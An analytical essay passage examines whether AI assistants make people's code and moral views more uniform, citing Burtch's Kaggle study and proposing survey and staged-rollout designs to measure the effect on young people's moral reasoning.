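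These results don't quite establish that approaches stayed as varied as before, because the margin of error for approaches includes a decline as steep as the one in wording. Burtch also trained software to recognise AI-written comments and used it to estimate how much of each contest's code AI had written. Where the AI share was ten percentage points higher, the distance between entries was 0.017 lower for wording and 0.009 lower for approach, and both differences were statistically significant. A second measure, which applies the e^H formula to the independent directions in which a contest's entries differ, is better evidence that approaches stayed varied. It declined clearly for wording, relative to its earlier trend, but showed no detectable change for approaches.

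Burtch explains this by saying that people specify some choices and leave others to the model. A contestant tells the assistant which method to use but not what to call the variables or how to load the data, so the model fills those in its usual way. The data fit this explanation: variable names and data loading became much more alike, but the choice of machine-learning algorithm did not.

The same distinction applies to Mara's case. If Ben asks a chatbot to argue that she should stay silent, he chooses the verdict and leaves the reasons to the chatbot. If he asks what she should do, he leaves both to it. In code, the parts left to the chatbot are mostly trivial, and it does no harm for thousands of programs to use the same random seed. In moral education, the reasons are much of what students are meant to learn, so students who leave them to a chatbot miss some of that learning, even if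 the class's verdicts still vary.

Results about code are a poor guide to moral views for other reasons too. Kaggle contestants compete for a place on a leaderboard, which gives them feedback and a reason to try something their rivals haven't. A student gets no comparable reward for an unusual view of loyalty, and may expect a lower mark for it. Burtch expects approaches to converge more where people have little incentive to be original and where they think the model knows better than they do. People who ask for moral advice are often unsure what to do, so they are more likely than an experienced contestant to let the model make the main choice.

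Differences between ethics essays are also harder to measure than differences between programs. Programs that use different methods do different things, which an embedding model can learn to recognise, but it would probably do worse at separating essays with opposite verdicts. Applying Burtch's design to ethics essays would require people or models to identify each essay's verdict and reasons, as Kim and colleagues did for published debates.

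One of Burtch's findings may carry over better. In contests whose entries were more alike, scores dropped further between the public leaderboard and the final one, which uses data the contestants haven't seen. Burtch treats this only as a correlation, but one would expect it if people who rely on the same source overlook the same things. Mill's argument for keeping unpopular opinions alive rests on the same concern.

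### What a trend in moral surveys could show

Style and code are only indirect evidence of moral views. Asking successive groups of young people the same moral questions would measure their views directly. For example, researchers could use the World Values Survey to compare the variance of young adults' ratings of acts such as euthanasia before and after late 2022.

Surveys would need large samples to detect a narrowing of views. Suppose 19 per cent of young people each have ten conversations with a chatbot about the same issue, and each conversation moves them 5 per cent of the way to its view. The variance in those users' views falls by 64 per cent, as in the averaging model. If the chatbot's view matches the national average, the variance among all young people falls by only about 12 per cent. Two surveys of 1,000 young people each would miss a fall of that size about half the time.

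Even a clear fall in the variety of young people's moral views wouldn't show that models had caused it. Elections, wars, changes in social media and the after-effects of the pandemic could also have changed those views since 2022. Some views were already converging, just as the computer-science abstracts were becoming more uniform before ChatGPT. Variety also falls when opinion shifts towards one side, whatever the cause. If the share of young people who accept gay relationships rises from 50 to 90 per cent, the effective number of verdicts falls from 2 to about 1.4, and a decades-old movement may be the cause.

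A flat trend in how much students' moral views differ wouldn't rule out an effect from chatbots either. Chatbots could be making those views more alike while one-sided video feeds offset the change.

Comparing users with non-users is difficult because the two groups differ in other ways. In the Youth AI Safety Institute survey, 36 per cent of 9-year-olds had used AI, compared with 73 per cent of 13-year-olds, so non-users tend to be younger. Older teenagers who avoid chatbots may have stricter parents or stronger convictions, and either could affect how varied their moral views are.

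Researchers could make a better comparison if an education authority introduced a chatbot to its schools in stages and chose the order by lottery. Each year, they could give the same dilemmas to students in schools that had the chatbot and in schools still waiting for it. Elections, wars and video feeds would affect both groups about equally. The researchers would need to compare the spread of answers between schools as well as within them, because a shared chatbot could make schools more alike even if students in each class still disagreed.
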